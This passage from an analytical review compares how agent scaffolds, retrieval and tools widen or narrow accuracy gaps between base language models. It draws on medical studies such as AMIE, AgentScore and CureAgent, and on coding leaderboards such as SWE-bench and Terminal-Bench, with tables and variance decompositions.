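| Agent, local collection only | 70.4 | 66.3 | 48.2 | 22.2 |
| Agent with external sources | 86.9 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 31.1 |

Fischer and colleagues argue that the scaffold, not the specific model, makes the system useful. The full agent improved all three models but widened the range of their scores from 7.0 to 31.1 points, a spread ratio of 4.4. The range also grew in log-odds. GPT-OSS-20B scored highest of the three without the agent, but with it finished about 31 points behind the two Qwen models, which ended half a point apart.

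Both stages of retrieval widened the gap between the models. External sources added 16.6 points for Qwen3.6 and 21.1 for Qwen3.8, but only 8.0 for GPT-OSS-20B. The base model controls when the agent searches beyond the local collection, and GPT-OSS-20B searched the web for only 17 of the 199 questions. It declined to answer 34% of all the questions, compared with 7% or 8% for the Qwen models. A scaffold that automatically searched the web whenever the local search failed might recover some of the lost points.

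Part of the gap reflects how well the model and the software work together, since the team developed the agent with Qwen models. GPT-OSS-20B scored 46.7% in its first run, partly because the software garbled some of its tool calls and the scoring program did not recognize answers in bold type. After the team fixed these faults, the model scored 56.3%. GPT-OSS-20B's plain score is probably also too low, because 25 of its runs ended without an answer, so the true gap between the plain models may be somewhat wider than 7 points.

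The models were much closer in accuracy on the questions they answered. With the full agent, 93.0% of Qwen3.6's answers, 94.6% of Qwen3.8's and 89.6% of GPT-OSS-20B's were correct. The choice of model may therefore matter less than the accuracy scores suggest for a hospital that can pass unanswered questions to a specialist. However, GPT-OSS-20B's answers were still wrong about twice as often as Qwen3.8's.

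### Leaving fewer decisions to the model

Reducing the number of decisions a model makes should reduce the effect of choosing one model over another. Suppose that a scaffold settles a share *q* of all cases in the same way whichever base model it contains, and that its accuracy on those cases is *a*. A model with accuracy *m* on the remaining cases then has this overall score:

score = *q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *m*

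Subtracting one model's score from another's cancels the first term, so the overall gap is (1 − *q*) times the gap on the remaining cases. Newly diagnosed patients make up about 45% of the discussions in HemaGuide's store of earlier cases. If flowcharts settled 45% of cases identically for every model, and two models differed by 20 points on the rest, their overall gap would be 11 points.

A scaffold can also have the model make suggestions and ordinary code test them. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) describes AgentScore, a system that creates short checklists to predict outcomes such as death in hospital. A language model proposes yes-or-no rules, such as whether the urea level in the blood is at or above a certain value. The model sees descriptions of the data and summary statistics, but no individual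 patient's record. Code tests each rule on patient data and rejects those that predict poorly or duplicate earlier ones. The model still has some influence after this step, because it screens the surviving rules for medical plausibility and proposes how to combine up to six of them. Code then scores each proposed checklist and sets the threshold for high risk.

The tests contributed far more than any other component. The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a patient who has the outcome scores higher than one who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. Over eight prediction tasks, the full system averaged 0.71, while a model that wrote the checklist without tests or feedback averaged 0.59. Removing repeated refinement, the filter for duplicates or the requirement for varied rules lowered AUROC by at most 0.02.

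Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues also ran the full system with GPT-5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3.2. GPT-5 did best on average, but they describe the differences as small, even though GPT-4o is a generation older. This is consistent with the tests narrowing the gap between models, but they did not run all three models without the tests, so they did not measure that effect. The checklist format may also keep the scores close. Decision trees, which face fewer restrictions, averaged only 0.73 on the same tasks, so even an excellent set of six rules may have little room to improve on 0.71.

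Testing many suggestions can compensate for a model that rarely makes good ones. Suppose one model proposes a useful rule 5% of the time and another 15% of the time, and that code recognizes every useful rule. The gap between their chances of having found one grows from 10 points after one attempt to 32 points after 20 attempts, when the chances are 64% and 96%. After 100 attempts, the number of proposal rounds in AgentScore, both chances exceed 99%. Because the gap widens before it closes, a scaffold that allows only a few attempts could make the choice of model matter more. The method also needs a reliable test. Code can check a risk rule against thousands of past patients, but it has no comparable way to check a treatment plan for one patient.

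The finished checklist does not use a language model. A doctor can add up the points by hand, so retiring GPT-5 would not change any patient's score.

However, taking decisions away from the model can lower accuracy if the model would have made them well. Ziletti and colleagues compared their agents with a fixed sequence of steps that writes a query, looks up the medical codes, runs the query and reports the result. No base model chooses the steps or revises the query. The sequence answered 50% of the questions correctly on the original format and 49% on the standardized one. The table shows the results when a base model controlled the steps instead, using the basic prompt in two general-purpose software frameworks, LangGraph and Strands.

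| Framework and data format | Sonnet 5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-OSS-120B | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, original | 79% | 75% | 53% | 26 points |
| Strands, original | 75% | 75% | 38% | 37 points |
| LangGraph, standardized | 71% | 75% | 59% | 16 points |
| Strands, standardized | 65% | 57% | 47% | 18 points |

Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek, the two stronger models, did better in every row when they controlled the workflow than when it followed a fixed sequence. GPT-OSS-120B did slightly better in LangGraph but worse in Strands. An institution that used the fixed sequence would not have to choose a model to control the workflow, but it would give up more than 20 points that Sonnet 5 or DeepSeek could add on the original format. An institution limited to GPT-OSS-120B would lose little or nothing by using the fixed sequence.

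### Faults that every model inherits

A scaffold that settles 45% of cases the same way for every base model narrows the overall gap by the same amount whether it settles them correctly or not, because its own accuracy cancels out of the formula for the gap. If its guideline is out of date, every base model that follows it gives the same outdated advice. If the scaffold in *AgentMD* always used its search program's first suggestion, every base model would get the wrong calculator for about 28% of the questions.

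Shared faults also make checking one model against another less useful. Suppose two base models are each wrong in 10% of cases. Both are wrong in 1% of cases if their errors are independent, but in about 5.3% if half of each model's errors come from a shared fault in the scaffold. In nearly all of those 5.3%, they give the same wrong answer, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

In the experiment by Fischer and colleagues, simple retrieval was a shared fault that lowered the accuracy of all three models by 18 to 31 points compared with no retrieval. When the five retrieved documents did not contain the answer, the Qwen models often concluded that it was unavailable and declined to respond, although they could sometimes have answered from memory. GPT-OSS-20B ended 162 of its 199 runs without an answer. A hospital that tested only this version might have blamed its model, but replacing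 the model would not have solved the problem.

Some faults are harder to notice because the output looks normal. Fischer and colleagues describe a case where the model supplies the identifier of a real but wrong paper. The agent then reads that paper and quotes it accurately, and none of the automatic checks detects a problem. Bayer's users found that automatic expansion of medical codes sometimes broadened the definition of a disease more than they intended. The query still ran and returned a plausible number. Because the system can store and reuse lists of codes, such a mistake could carry over to later analyses, whichever base model runs them.

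The evaluation software can also have faults that affect every model tested. Fischer and colleagues at first found no improvement in how well retrieved passages supported the agent's answers, for two models over three runs, because the logs had left out some of the passages the agents had read. The improvement appeared once the team recorded them. Agreement between base models is therefore weak evidence when they are all evaluated with the same software.

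But a shared fault does not always affect the models equally. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) gave agents access to PHREEQC, a program that simulates chemical reactions in water. The agents answered 158 multiple-choice questions, most of which asked for a number from the simulation. One version of the scaffold put the program's report in the model's input, while the other saved the report as a file and gave the model a table of contents. Many agent scaffolds save long outputs as files to keep them from filling the input. The table shows accuracy in percent.

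| Condition | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.1 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No simulator | 39.9 | 46.2 | 34.2 | 32.9 | 36.1 | 13.3 |
| Report in the input | 88.0 | 91.1 | 70.9 | 65.8 | 67.7 | 25.3 |
| Report as a file | 87.3 | 91.8 | 75.3 | 57.0 | 57.0 | 34.8 |

The scores without the simulator are close to chance, so a floor effect may hide differences between the plain models. Comparing the two ways of delivering the report avoids this problem, and the range of scores was almost 10 points wider with files. When Zhang and colleagues averaged repeated runs, GPT-5.1 scored about 11 points lower with the file and GPT-5.2 about 8 points lower, while the Claude models and GPT-5.4 changed by less than one point.

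PHREEQC always gives the same output for the same input, so the researchers re-ran all 11,007 simulations the agents had requested to see where the answers went wrong. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had calculated the right value about as often as before. But the three GPT models left PHREEQC's report unopened in 42% to 60% of runs and usually read a second output file they had set up themselves, which gave the same values with more digits. In one case, the report listed a pH of 2.751 and the second file listed 2.75065. GPT-5.1 cut off the extra digits and chose 2.750, a wrong option. Sonnet 4.6 skipped the report in only about a tenth of runs and almost never made this mistake.

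An instruction to round correctly did not help. An instruction that named the report as the authoritative source nearly stopped the agents from skipping it, and they then answered correctly about 99% of the time when they had seen the right value. GPT-5.4 gained about eight points, although the problem had not been visible in its overall score. A hospital's agent could fail in the same way if it saved a guideline to a file and the base model answered from its own earlier summary instead. Comparing final scores might not reveal this, so the hospital would also have to check which document the model had read.

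A missing guideline may be safer than a wrong one. Fischer and colleagues removed the source papers for 50 questions from the collection and blocked access to the web. Each model then declined to answer 80% to 89% of the questions it had answered correctly with the paper present. An outdated guideline gives a model no such reason to decline, because it contains a clear answer to the question. Models without a scaffold can at least give different answers about a revised rule when their training ended at different times, but those differences may disappear if the scaffold supplies the old text to all of them.

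It is uncertain how far a model would follow a wrong guideline that conflicts with correct information from its training. Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which models favored text written by a language model over retrieved text when the two conflicted. Fischer and colleagues describe RefusalBench, which tests whether models detect passages deliberately made contradictory, incomplete or otherwise misleading. A hospital could adapt this method by replacing a current treatment threshold with an outdated one and testing several base models on the same patient cases. If only the stronger models flagged the error, it would widen the gap between models. If none did, their scores could stay close together while they all gave the same wrong advice.

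## What happens when a newer model is put in the same scaffold

When a supplier retires a base model, a hospital often keeps its scaffold and moves to a newer model from the same family. If the scaffold narrows the differences between model generations, accuracy should change little. Google's researchers tested this kind of replacement in simulation with AMIE, a research system that talks with patients by text and plans their care over several visits.

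### AMIE's two agents

*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides the work between a dialogue agent and a management agent. The dialogue agent replies to the patient within a few seconds. For each message, its base model plans what to do next, drafts a reply and revises the draft against a set of quality criteria. The team calls this sequence the chain of reasoning. The agent also keeps a summary of the patient, a list of likely diagnoses and the current plan, and carries them over between visits.

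The management agent writes the plan. It searches 627 documents from NICE and BMJ Best Practice, a British reference work for doctors, and puts up to 256,000 tokens of their full text into the model's input. While the search runs, the model writes four draft plans without the guidelines. A final call merges and refines the drafts using the guidelines and adds citations to individual recommendations. This takes about 80 seconds, so the dialogue agent keeps talking and uses the latest plan it has.

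In the main study, specialists compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians on 100 fictional cases, with actors playing the patients. They judged AMIE's overall plan appropriate in 95% of first visits and the physicians' in 72%. AMIE's base model was Gemini 1.5 Flash, with additional training in medical conversation. Gemini 1.5 Flash was already old when the article appeared in June 2026.

### Two generations of Gemini

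The supplement to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* reports a simulated repeat of the study with three base models: Gemini 1.5 Flash, its medically trained version and the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each ran with a basic prompt, with the chain of reasoning alone, with the management agent alone, and with the two together. Gemini 2.5 Flash also played the patients and rated each of 300 visits as favorable or unfavorable on 25 criteria. The table shows the average percentage of favorable ratings for the two models without medical training, with all criteria weighted equally.

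| Criteria | 1.5 Flash, basic prompt | 1.5 Flash, full scaffold | 2.5 Flash, basic prompt | 2.5 Flash, full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking and communication (7) | 84.7 | 91.6 | 97.4 | 98.8 |
| Diagnosis and management (9) | 88.5 | 90.4 | 97.0 | 96.6 |
| Management reasoning (9) | 75.8 | 86.4 | 95.6 | 97.9 |
| All 25 | 82.8 | 89.3 | 96.6 | 97.7 |

The scaffold raised the older model's average by about six points and the newer model's by about one. The gap between them fell from 13.8 points to 8.4, a spread ratio of 0.61.

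The older model with the scaffold scored lower than the newer model without it on all 25 criteria. The scaffold closed slightly less than half of the average gap between the two models. The appropriateness of the management plan is probably the most important criterion for a hospital, and the scaffold raised the older model's score on it only from 77.7% to 79.0%. The newer model scored 95.0% with a basic prompt and 93.7% with the scaffold.

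Nearly all of the narrowing of the gap between the models came from the chain of reasoning. With that component alone, the models averaged 89.2% and 97.7%, about the same as with the full scaffold, which adds the management agent. However, the simulation left out the criteria on guideline use, where the management agent should help most. In a separate test on 20 other scenarios, guideline retrieval improved the plans, but that test used another Gemini model as judge and did not compare older and newer models.

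The scaffold cut the older model's unfavorable ratings from 17.2% to 10.7%, a 38% reduction, and those of the newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 3.4% to 2.3%, a 31% reduction. Liévin and colleagues describe the effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash as "little to no improvement", which is fair in percentage points, but at 3.4% the model had almost no room to improve. The gap between the two models' averages shrank by about 39% in percentage points but only about 9% in log-odds, so most of the narrowing depends on the scale used.

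On history-taking, communication and management reasoning, the scaffold removed about half of the newer model's few unfavorable ratings. On diagnosis and management, the model received 81 unfavorable ratings out of 2,700 without the scaffold and 92 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The scaffold therefore seems to help the newer model conduct the visit but not make clinical decisions.

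The grading probably made the ceiling effect worse, because it counted "Fair" as favorable for management reasoning and 3 out of 5 as favorable for history-taking and communication. The grader was also Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it may have favored that model. For the configuration that human specialists had tested, the grader found the management plan appropriate in only 72.3% of visits, whereas the specialists approved 95% to 98% of the overall plans, depending on the visit. The specialists used the stricter cutoff, so leniency does not explain their higher approval rate, although they rated conversations with actors instead of simulated patients. If specialists graded both model generations, the gap might be much smaller than 13.8 points even without the scaffold.

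### Does the scaffold narrow the gap or become redundant?

Liévin and colleagues conclude from their simulations that parts of the scaffold and the extra training may not be strictly necessary as base models improve. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* goes further, arguing that stronger models make scaffolds redundant and that a scaffold that does not keep up with the models becomes a burden. On this view, the scaffold made Gemini 1.5 Flash reason in steps and consult guidelines, but a newer model does enough of this unprompted.

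The same scores also support the claim that a scaffold makes the choice of model matter less. The gap between the two models shrank by 5.4 points, and the newer model gained 5.4 points less than the older one. These two figures are always equal because both come from adding and subtracting the same four scores. Whenever a scaffold helps a newer model less than an older one, the result can therefore be read as evidence that the scaffold narrows the gap between models or that it is redundant for the newer one.

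If the scaffold brings the older model close to the newer one, a hospital can keep the older model. If the newer model performs as well without the scaffold as with it, the hospital can remove the scaffold but needs the newer model. In the AMIE simulation, a hospital using the older model with a basic prompt would gain about six points by adding the scaffold, or about 14 by switching to the newer model. Adding the scaffold after the switch would gain about one more point. These results suggest that the newer model makes the scaffold largely redundant, at least for the skills the simulation measured.

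Several further experiments would help to separate the two explanations:

- **Harder cases.** If the newer model scored around 70% on its own and the scaffold still added nothing, the ceiling could no longer explain the missing gain. If the scaffold helped again, it would not be redundant.
- **Missing information.** Researchers could test both models on guidelines published after their training ended, or on facts available only in a hospital's own records. A scaffold that supplies these should remain useful however capable the model is.
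- **A third generation.** If the scaffold narrows differences, the older models should stay close to each new one inside it. If it only becomes redundant, they should fall further behind, while the newest model does as well without the scaffold as with it.
- **Behavior without the scaffold.** Researchers could check whether the newer model already performs the steps that the scaffold imposes.

The AMIE simulation provides some evidence that a newer model can do part of a medical interview well without a scaffold. With a basic prompt, Gemini 1.5 Flash received a favorable rating for asking about family history in 64.3% of visits, and the scaffold raised this to 84.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 95.0% with the basic prompt.

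The Decoder notes an exception to its argument. MIRA, a medical agent that works inside a simulated health record, has 11 tools through which it can order tests, prescribe drugs and admit patients. A better base model would still need a connection to the record to do any of this. A hospital could no longer need a scaffold's reasoning steps but still need its tools.

### Does information stay useful to newer models?

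Liévin and colleagues also built RxQA, a test of 600 multiple-choice questions about medicines. Of these, 300 come from the British National Formulary and 300 from American drug labels, the official texts on doses, interactions and risks. The models answered once from memory and once with the relevant labels in the input. Comparing the two results tests the effect of correct reference text without the rest of the scaffold. The table gives accuracy in percent on the American questions.

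| Model | From memory | With labels | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48.1 | 69.0 | 20.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.7 | 71.9 | 10.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.5 | 74.8 | 9.3 |
| o3 | 70.1 | 76.5 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5 | 71.7 | 76.3 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.1 | 74.7 | 1.6 |
| Range | 25.0 | 7.5 | |
| Range without Gemini 1.5 Flash | 11.4 | 4.6 | |

The labels narrowed the range of scores by 70%, and by almost as much in log-odds, but the question selection exaggerates this effect. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote the questions, and the team kept those it answered wrongly from memory and correctly with the label. Pharmacists then revised them. This selection lowers Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from memory and raises its gain from the labels. Without that model, the labels still narrowed the range by 60%, so the selection explains only part of the narrowing. With 300 questions, each score has a confidence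 interval of about plus or minus five points, so the five remaining models may be practically equal once they have the labels.

On these questions, the older model with the labels (69.0%) scored slightly higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash from memory (65.5%) but lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro (73.1%). In the simulated visits, by contrast, the scaffold never raised the older model to the level of the newer ones, probably because reference texts don't supply the skill of taking a history or weighing several problems at once.

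AMIE has to find the labels itself, which is a more realistic test. Its score on the American questions rose from 59.0% to 72.0% with Gemini 1.5 Flash and from 74.0% to 76.3% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the gap between the two models fell from 15.0 points to 4.3. No model with labels scored above 77%. Either applying a label to a patient is still difficult, or some official answers are disputable, in which case the models may be close to the highest score achievable in practice.

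Search had the opposite effect on another test. In *CureAgent*, a prize-winning entry in a competition on treatment decisions called CURE-Bench, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *CureAgent*, ran three Gemini models with and without a general search tool. These are their scores on the competition's private test set:

| Model | Without search | With search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.1 | 69.6 | 6.5 |
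| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.8 | 74.8 | 7.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.0 | 81.3 | 10.3 |
| Range | 7.9 | 11.7 | |

The newest model gained the most, and the spread ratio is 1.48. Search therefore still helped the newer generation, and it did not make up for using an older model. In RxQA, the models received exactly the labels they needed, but here, as in the breast cancer study, they had to decide what to search for and which results to trust. A stronger model may do both better. The evidence outside medicine is also mixed. Scaffold choice mattered less for newer Claude models on software tasks, but this did not hold consistently on GAIA.

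### Scaffolds built around one model

Replacing the model is harder if the developers trained it for the scaffold. The competition's baseline system, TxAgent, runs on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model specially trained to use more than 200 biomedical tools. Xie and Zhang tested whether a more powerful model could simply replace it. TxAgent scored 69.3 on the private test set, compared with 47.6 for GPT-OSS-20B, 39.9 for GPT-OSS-120B and 29.7 for Llama-3.1-8B without the special training. The best of the eight open alternatives, the small medical model MedGemma 4B, scored 54.4.

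Xie and Zhang explain that models not trained on these tools have trouble retrieving the evidence. If that is right, the choice of model matters a lot in this scaffold, and a larger model can be a worse choice than a small one trained to use the tools. But they don't say in their table whether the other models had access to the tools. If those models answered without them, the table compares an agent with plain models, and a larger model might still do well in TxAgent's place after the same training.

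CureAgent keeps TxAgent for finding evidence and adds a second model to interpret it. One TxAgent combined with Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 74.7, more than either did alone. Xie and Zhang then ran TxAgent in three groups of ten, gave each group's evidence to a separate copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and took a vote on the answer. This version scored 81.4, and 83.8 when the Gemini models could also search. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash in a scaffold therefore outscored the newer Gemini 3 Pro on its own, which scored 71.0.

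Gemini 3 Pro with only search scored 81.3, matching the score of the 30 TxAgents and three older Gemini models without search. This supports the argument that much of that scaffold is redundant. Xie and Zhang expect their design to accept stronger models without retraining, but they did not test Gemini 3 Pro in it. The model might have scored well above 83.8 there, or the design's retrieval might have added nothing to the model's own searches.

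AMIE's medically trained model scored lower in the full scaffold than the ordinary Gemini 1.5 Flash, averaging 87.4% across the 25 criteria compared with 89.3%. The trained model took better histories, but the ordinary one wrote more appropriate plans. The supplement suggests that the training may have weakened the model's ability to follow new instructions, which the scaffold relies on. A developer who trains a model for one scaffold also has to repeat the training, or do without it, when the supplier retires that model.

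Heydari, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *The anatomy of a personal health agent*, built a scaffold around Gemini 2.0 without training the model. The system answers health questions using data from fitness trackers, blood tests and other sources. One agent analyzes the data, another supplies medical knowledge and a third coaches the user, while a coordinating program assigns the work.

Heydari and colleagues checked whether the gains depended on Gemini by also running GPT and Claude models on identical tasks, each with and without the scaffold. This is the right setup for measuring a spread ratio. The tasks were planning a data analysis, writing the code for it, answering medical exam questions and diagnosing self-reported symptoms. The team reports that the scaffold improved the other models too, and calls its design "model agnostic".

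The article does not report whether the models' scores were closer with the scaffold than without it, although supplementary tables list the individual scores. The check covered only the data and medical agents, not the coach or the complete system.

The results for Gemini suggest which gains could disappear with a newer model. The scaffold raised the average quality of analysis plans from 53.7% to 75.6%. The largest gain was in checking whether there were enough data to answer the question, where the score rose from 5.3% to 66.5%. The score for choosing statistical tests, where Gemini was already strong without the scaffold, did not change significantly. Accuracy on more than 2,000 exam questions rose only from 81.8% to 83.6%. If newer models learn to look for missing data unprompted, the largest gain would shrink.

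### General models against clinical products

If newer models make medical scaffolds redundant, a general model might outperform a product built specially for doctors. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, compared three general models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two widely used products that rely heavily on retrieving medical literature. They used 500 exam questions from MedQA and 500 prompts from HealthBench, which scores answers against criteria agreed by physicians. These are the results in percent from the preprint of December 2025:

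| System | MedQA | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.2 | 97.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.6 | 90.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.4 | 87.7 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 74.3 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 75.2 |

The study later appeared in *Nature Medicine* with newer general models. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports that these were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and that they again did better on several benchmarks. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, calls the study contested and the debate about it heated.

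The preprint's evidence is much stronger for HealthBench than for MedQA. On MedQA, neither product differed significantly from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and some of the questions may have been in the models' training data. On HealthBench, the products lost most clearly on completeness, communication and awareness of context. Some of that could be because they give short answers with references, which may suit a busy doctor better than they fit the scoring criteria. The grader, GPT-4.1, and the top-scoring model were both made by OpenAI.

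Even a fair comparison of this kind could not isolate the scaffold's effect, because the base models inside the products are unknown. If OpenEvidence's base model would score 60% on HealthBench without the scaffold, the scaffold would have added about 14 points, and the product would trail GPT-5 only because its base model is weaker. If the base model would score 90% alone, the scaffold would have lowered its score by about 16 points. Vishwanath and colleagues mention both possibilities, noting that retrieval can hurt when it finds the wrong material or the model integrates it poorly, and that frontier models may be stronger.

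The companies could settle the question by testing a product's current base model, and ideally a second model, with and without the product's retrieval and workflow.

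## Experiments that cross models with scaffolds outside medicine

A crossed experiment runs every chosen model in every chosen scaffold on the same tasks. Some of the largest such experiments come from software engineering and general computer work, where a program can grade thousands of attempts. They rarely test models without tools, because such models cannot edit a project's files or search the web. They therefore show whether the performance gap between models changes from one scaffold to another, but give only indirect evidence about whether the gap is narrower with a scaffold than without one.

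### How a crossed experiment divides the variation

A crossed experiment divides the variation in scores among model effects, scaffold effects and interactions, here called pairing effects. The variance from each kind of effect is the average of its squared effects, and its share is that variance divided by the total. For the invented scaffold R, the model, scaffold and pairing effects are 6.5, 11.5 and 3.5 points. Their squares are about 42, 132 and 12, so models account for 23% of the variance, scaffolds for 71% and pairings for 7%.

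These shares depend on which models and scaffolds the experiment includes. Suppose the experimenter drops the plain models and compares R with scaffold P, in which the two models scored 70% and 90%. The model effects are still 6.5 points, but the scaffold effects shrink to 1.5 because both scaffolds work well. The models' share rises from 23% to 74%, although neither model has changed. Adding a very weak model also raises the models' share.

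A large model share doesn't rule out narrowing. If an experiment has two scaffolds, and the whole pairing part comes from one of them shrinking every gap between models, then

spread ratio = (1 − *r*) / (1 + *r*)

where *r* is the square root of the pairing share divided by the model share. For R and the plain models, *r* is 0.54 and the spread ratio is 0.3. If models had a share of 81% and pairings only 5%, *r* would be 0.25 and the spread ratio could still be as low as 0.6. The same 5% could also come from widening, changes in ranking or random error, so one has to look at the scores themselves.

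### Coding agents on public leaderboards

Bulut divided the variation on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real faults from open-source Python projects. An agent solves a task if its changes to the code pass the project's hidden tests. His item-response analysis estimates the difficulty of every task and the ability of every agent together:

log-odds of solving a task = model effect + scaffold effect + pairing effect − task difficulty

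Over all 166 runs on the leaderboard, models account for 53% of the variance in ability, scaffolds for 38% and pairings of the two for 9%. This split is unreliable because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold, and 39 of the 65 scaffolds ran with only one model. If a company submits one run with its own model in its own scaffold and scores 75%, the score could equally reflect a strong model in an average scaffold or an average model in a strong scaffold. The split then depends mainly on the analysis's starting assumption that model effects and scaffold effects both follow bell-shaped distributions. The 34 runs that did not disclose their model make this worse, since Bulut had to treat each as a separate model.

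He therefore repeatedly removed runs whose model appeared in only one scaffold, or whose scaffold had only one model, until no such runs remained. In this connected core of 35 runs, with 10 models and 10 scaffolds, models account for 81% of the variance, scaffolds for 14% and pairings for 5%. These estimates are still imprecise, with intervals of 54% to 93% for models and 2% to 39% for scaffolds, so even this analysis hardly rules out the first split.

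Most of the increase in the models' share, from 53% over all runs to 81% in the core, seems to come from larger differences between the core's models rather than from better separation. The variance between models was 1.66 over all runs and 5.11 in the core, while the variance between scaffolds fell only from 1.19 to 0.85. If the models in the core had been as similar as those on the whole leaderboard, their share would have been about 59%.

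A pairing share of 5% is also larger in practice than it sounds, because the typical pairing effect in the core is 0.56 in log-odds, enough to raise the chance of solving a task from 50% to 64%. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had its best result, 53%, in EPAM's scaffold, but GPT-4o solved only 26% of tasks there, compared with 38% to 39% in two other scaffolds. In 15 comparisons of two models in the same two scaffolds, the models' order reversed twice, both times with a small gap.

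Some of the variance attributed to the pairing of model and scaffold is error. Repeated submissions with the same model and scaffold names had scores that differed by more than chance in the tasks would explain. Bulut also found and removed two faulty result files, one of which marked every task as failed although the run had reported a score of 69.6%. Keeping them would have raised the pairing variance over all runs from 0.29 to 1.67.

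Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks in a computer terminal, provides a better test because 29 of its 55 models ran in more than one scaffold and most runs made five attempts per task. Models account for 88% of the variance, scaffolds for 8% and particular pairings of the two for 4%, with much narrower intervals (82% to 93% for models). Bulut also estimated each model's ability from its runs in other scaffolds. Over 25 models, this estimate had a correlation of 0.95 with the model's ability in Terminus 2, the benchmark's reference scaffold. When he predicted the score of a new pairing of a known model and a known scaffold, he was off by 4.1 points on average. Using only the model's average score in other scaffolds gave an error of 4.9 points, so knowing the scaffold improved the prediction only a little.

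These leaderboards probably understate how much a scaffold can matter, because developers choose the model and scaffold together and have little reason to submit a combination that works badly. Bulut notes that, for the same reason, none of his estimates shows cause and effect.

### Three models in three scaffolds

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* by choosing the combinations themselves. They ran three models with downloadable weights in three scaffolds on 642 coding tasks. Mini-swe-agent offers only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files and have no such limit. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved and the difference in percentage points between the best and worst models. It also shows that difference for the 51 hardest tasks.

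| Scaffold | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Inkling | Range | Range, 51 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | 95.6 | 97.5 | 89.9 | 7.6 | 31.4 |
| Pi | 96.6 | 96.0 | 84.1 | 12.5 | 45.1 |
| OpenCode | 96.4 | 97.7 | 91.6 | 6.1 | 25.5 |

Compared with the simplest scaffold, Pi widened the range (a spread ratio of 1.64) and OpenCode narrowed it (0.80), although both add the same kinds of tools. Almost all of the difference comes from Inkling, the weakest model. Its loss of 5.8 points in Pi is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its gain of 1.7 points in OpenCode could be. A hospital's conclusion about whether file tools help weaker models catch up could therefore depend on which scaffold it read about.

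The scores of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 hardly changed between scaffolds. This is partly a ceiling effect, since both models solved at least 95.6% of the tasks in every scaffold. But their scores also varied less than Inkling's on the 51 hard tasks, where there was more room for scores to differ. GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 of these tasks in every scaffold and Kimi K3 solved between 41 and 45, while Inkling solved between 21 and 32.

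Dan and colleagues divided the variance of individual outcomes, scored 1 if the attempt solves the task and 0 if it fails. This adds task difficulty as a source of variation. The task accounts for 31.7% of the variance, the model for 2.65%, the scaffold for 0.29% and the pairing of model and scaffold for 0.36%. The remaining 65.0% combines luck with the tendency of particular agents to fail on particular tasks, and the two can't be separated because each agent tried each task only once.

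These figures look different from Bulut's because the two analyses divide different totals. Bulut's shares cover only differences in ability between agents, while these also include the task and an unexplained remainder. Without those two, the model accounts for 80% of what is left, the scaffold for 9% and the pairing of the two for 11%, which is close to Bulut's results for the connected core.

The choice of model can be important even though it explained only a small share of the variance in individual outcomes. Averaged over the scaffolds, Inkling failed on 11.5% of the tasks and Kimi K3 on 2.9%, nearly a fourfold difference. When almost all attempts succeed, even a large relative difference in failure rates explains little of the variance.

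### Stronger models and different mistakes

Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, studied 19 agents built from 8 frameworks and 14 models on SWE-bench Verified. They report that the gap between frameworks fell from 19.4 points to 3.8 and then to 0.9 over three generations of Claude, and conclude that frameworks matter less as models improve.

The first two figures compare SWE-agent with OpenHands, whose instructions are 16 times as long. The same four scores also show how far apart the two models were in each framework:

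| | SWE-agent | OpenHands | Gap between frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | 53.0% | 19.4 points |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 66.6% | 70.4% | 3.8 points |
| Gap between models | 33.0 points | 17.4 points | |

OpenHands had a spread ratio of 0.53 relative to SWE-agent, and the ratio was almost the same in log-odds. As in the AMIE simulation, the result supports both the view that the framework makes less difference with the newer model and the view that the choice between the two models makes less difference in the more detailed framework. This is some of the best evidence for the claim outside medicine, but the runs took place at different times. Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and if the frameworks were run with different versions, part of the 19.4 points comes from the difference between those versions.

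The evidence for the later steps of the trend is weaker. A third framework, EPAM-AI, reached 76.8% with Claude 4 Sonnet, which widens the range for that model from 3.8 to 10.2 points. The 0.9-point difference is for Claude Opus 4.5 in a different pair of frameworks, OpenHands and Sonar. It could be small because Opus is less sensitive to the choice of framework or because those two frameworks are equally good.

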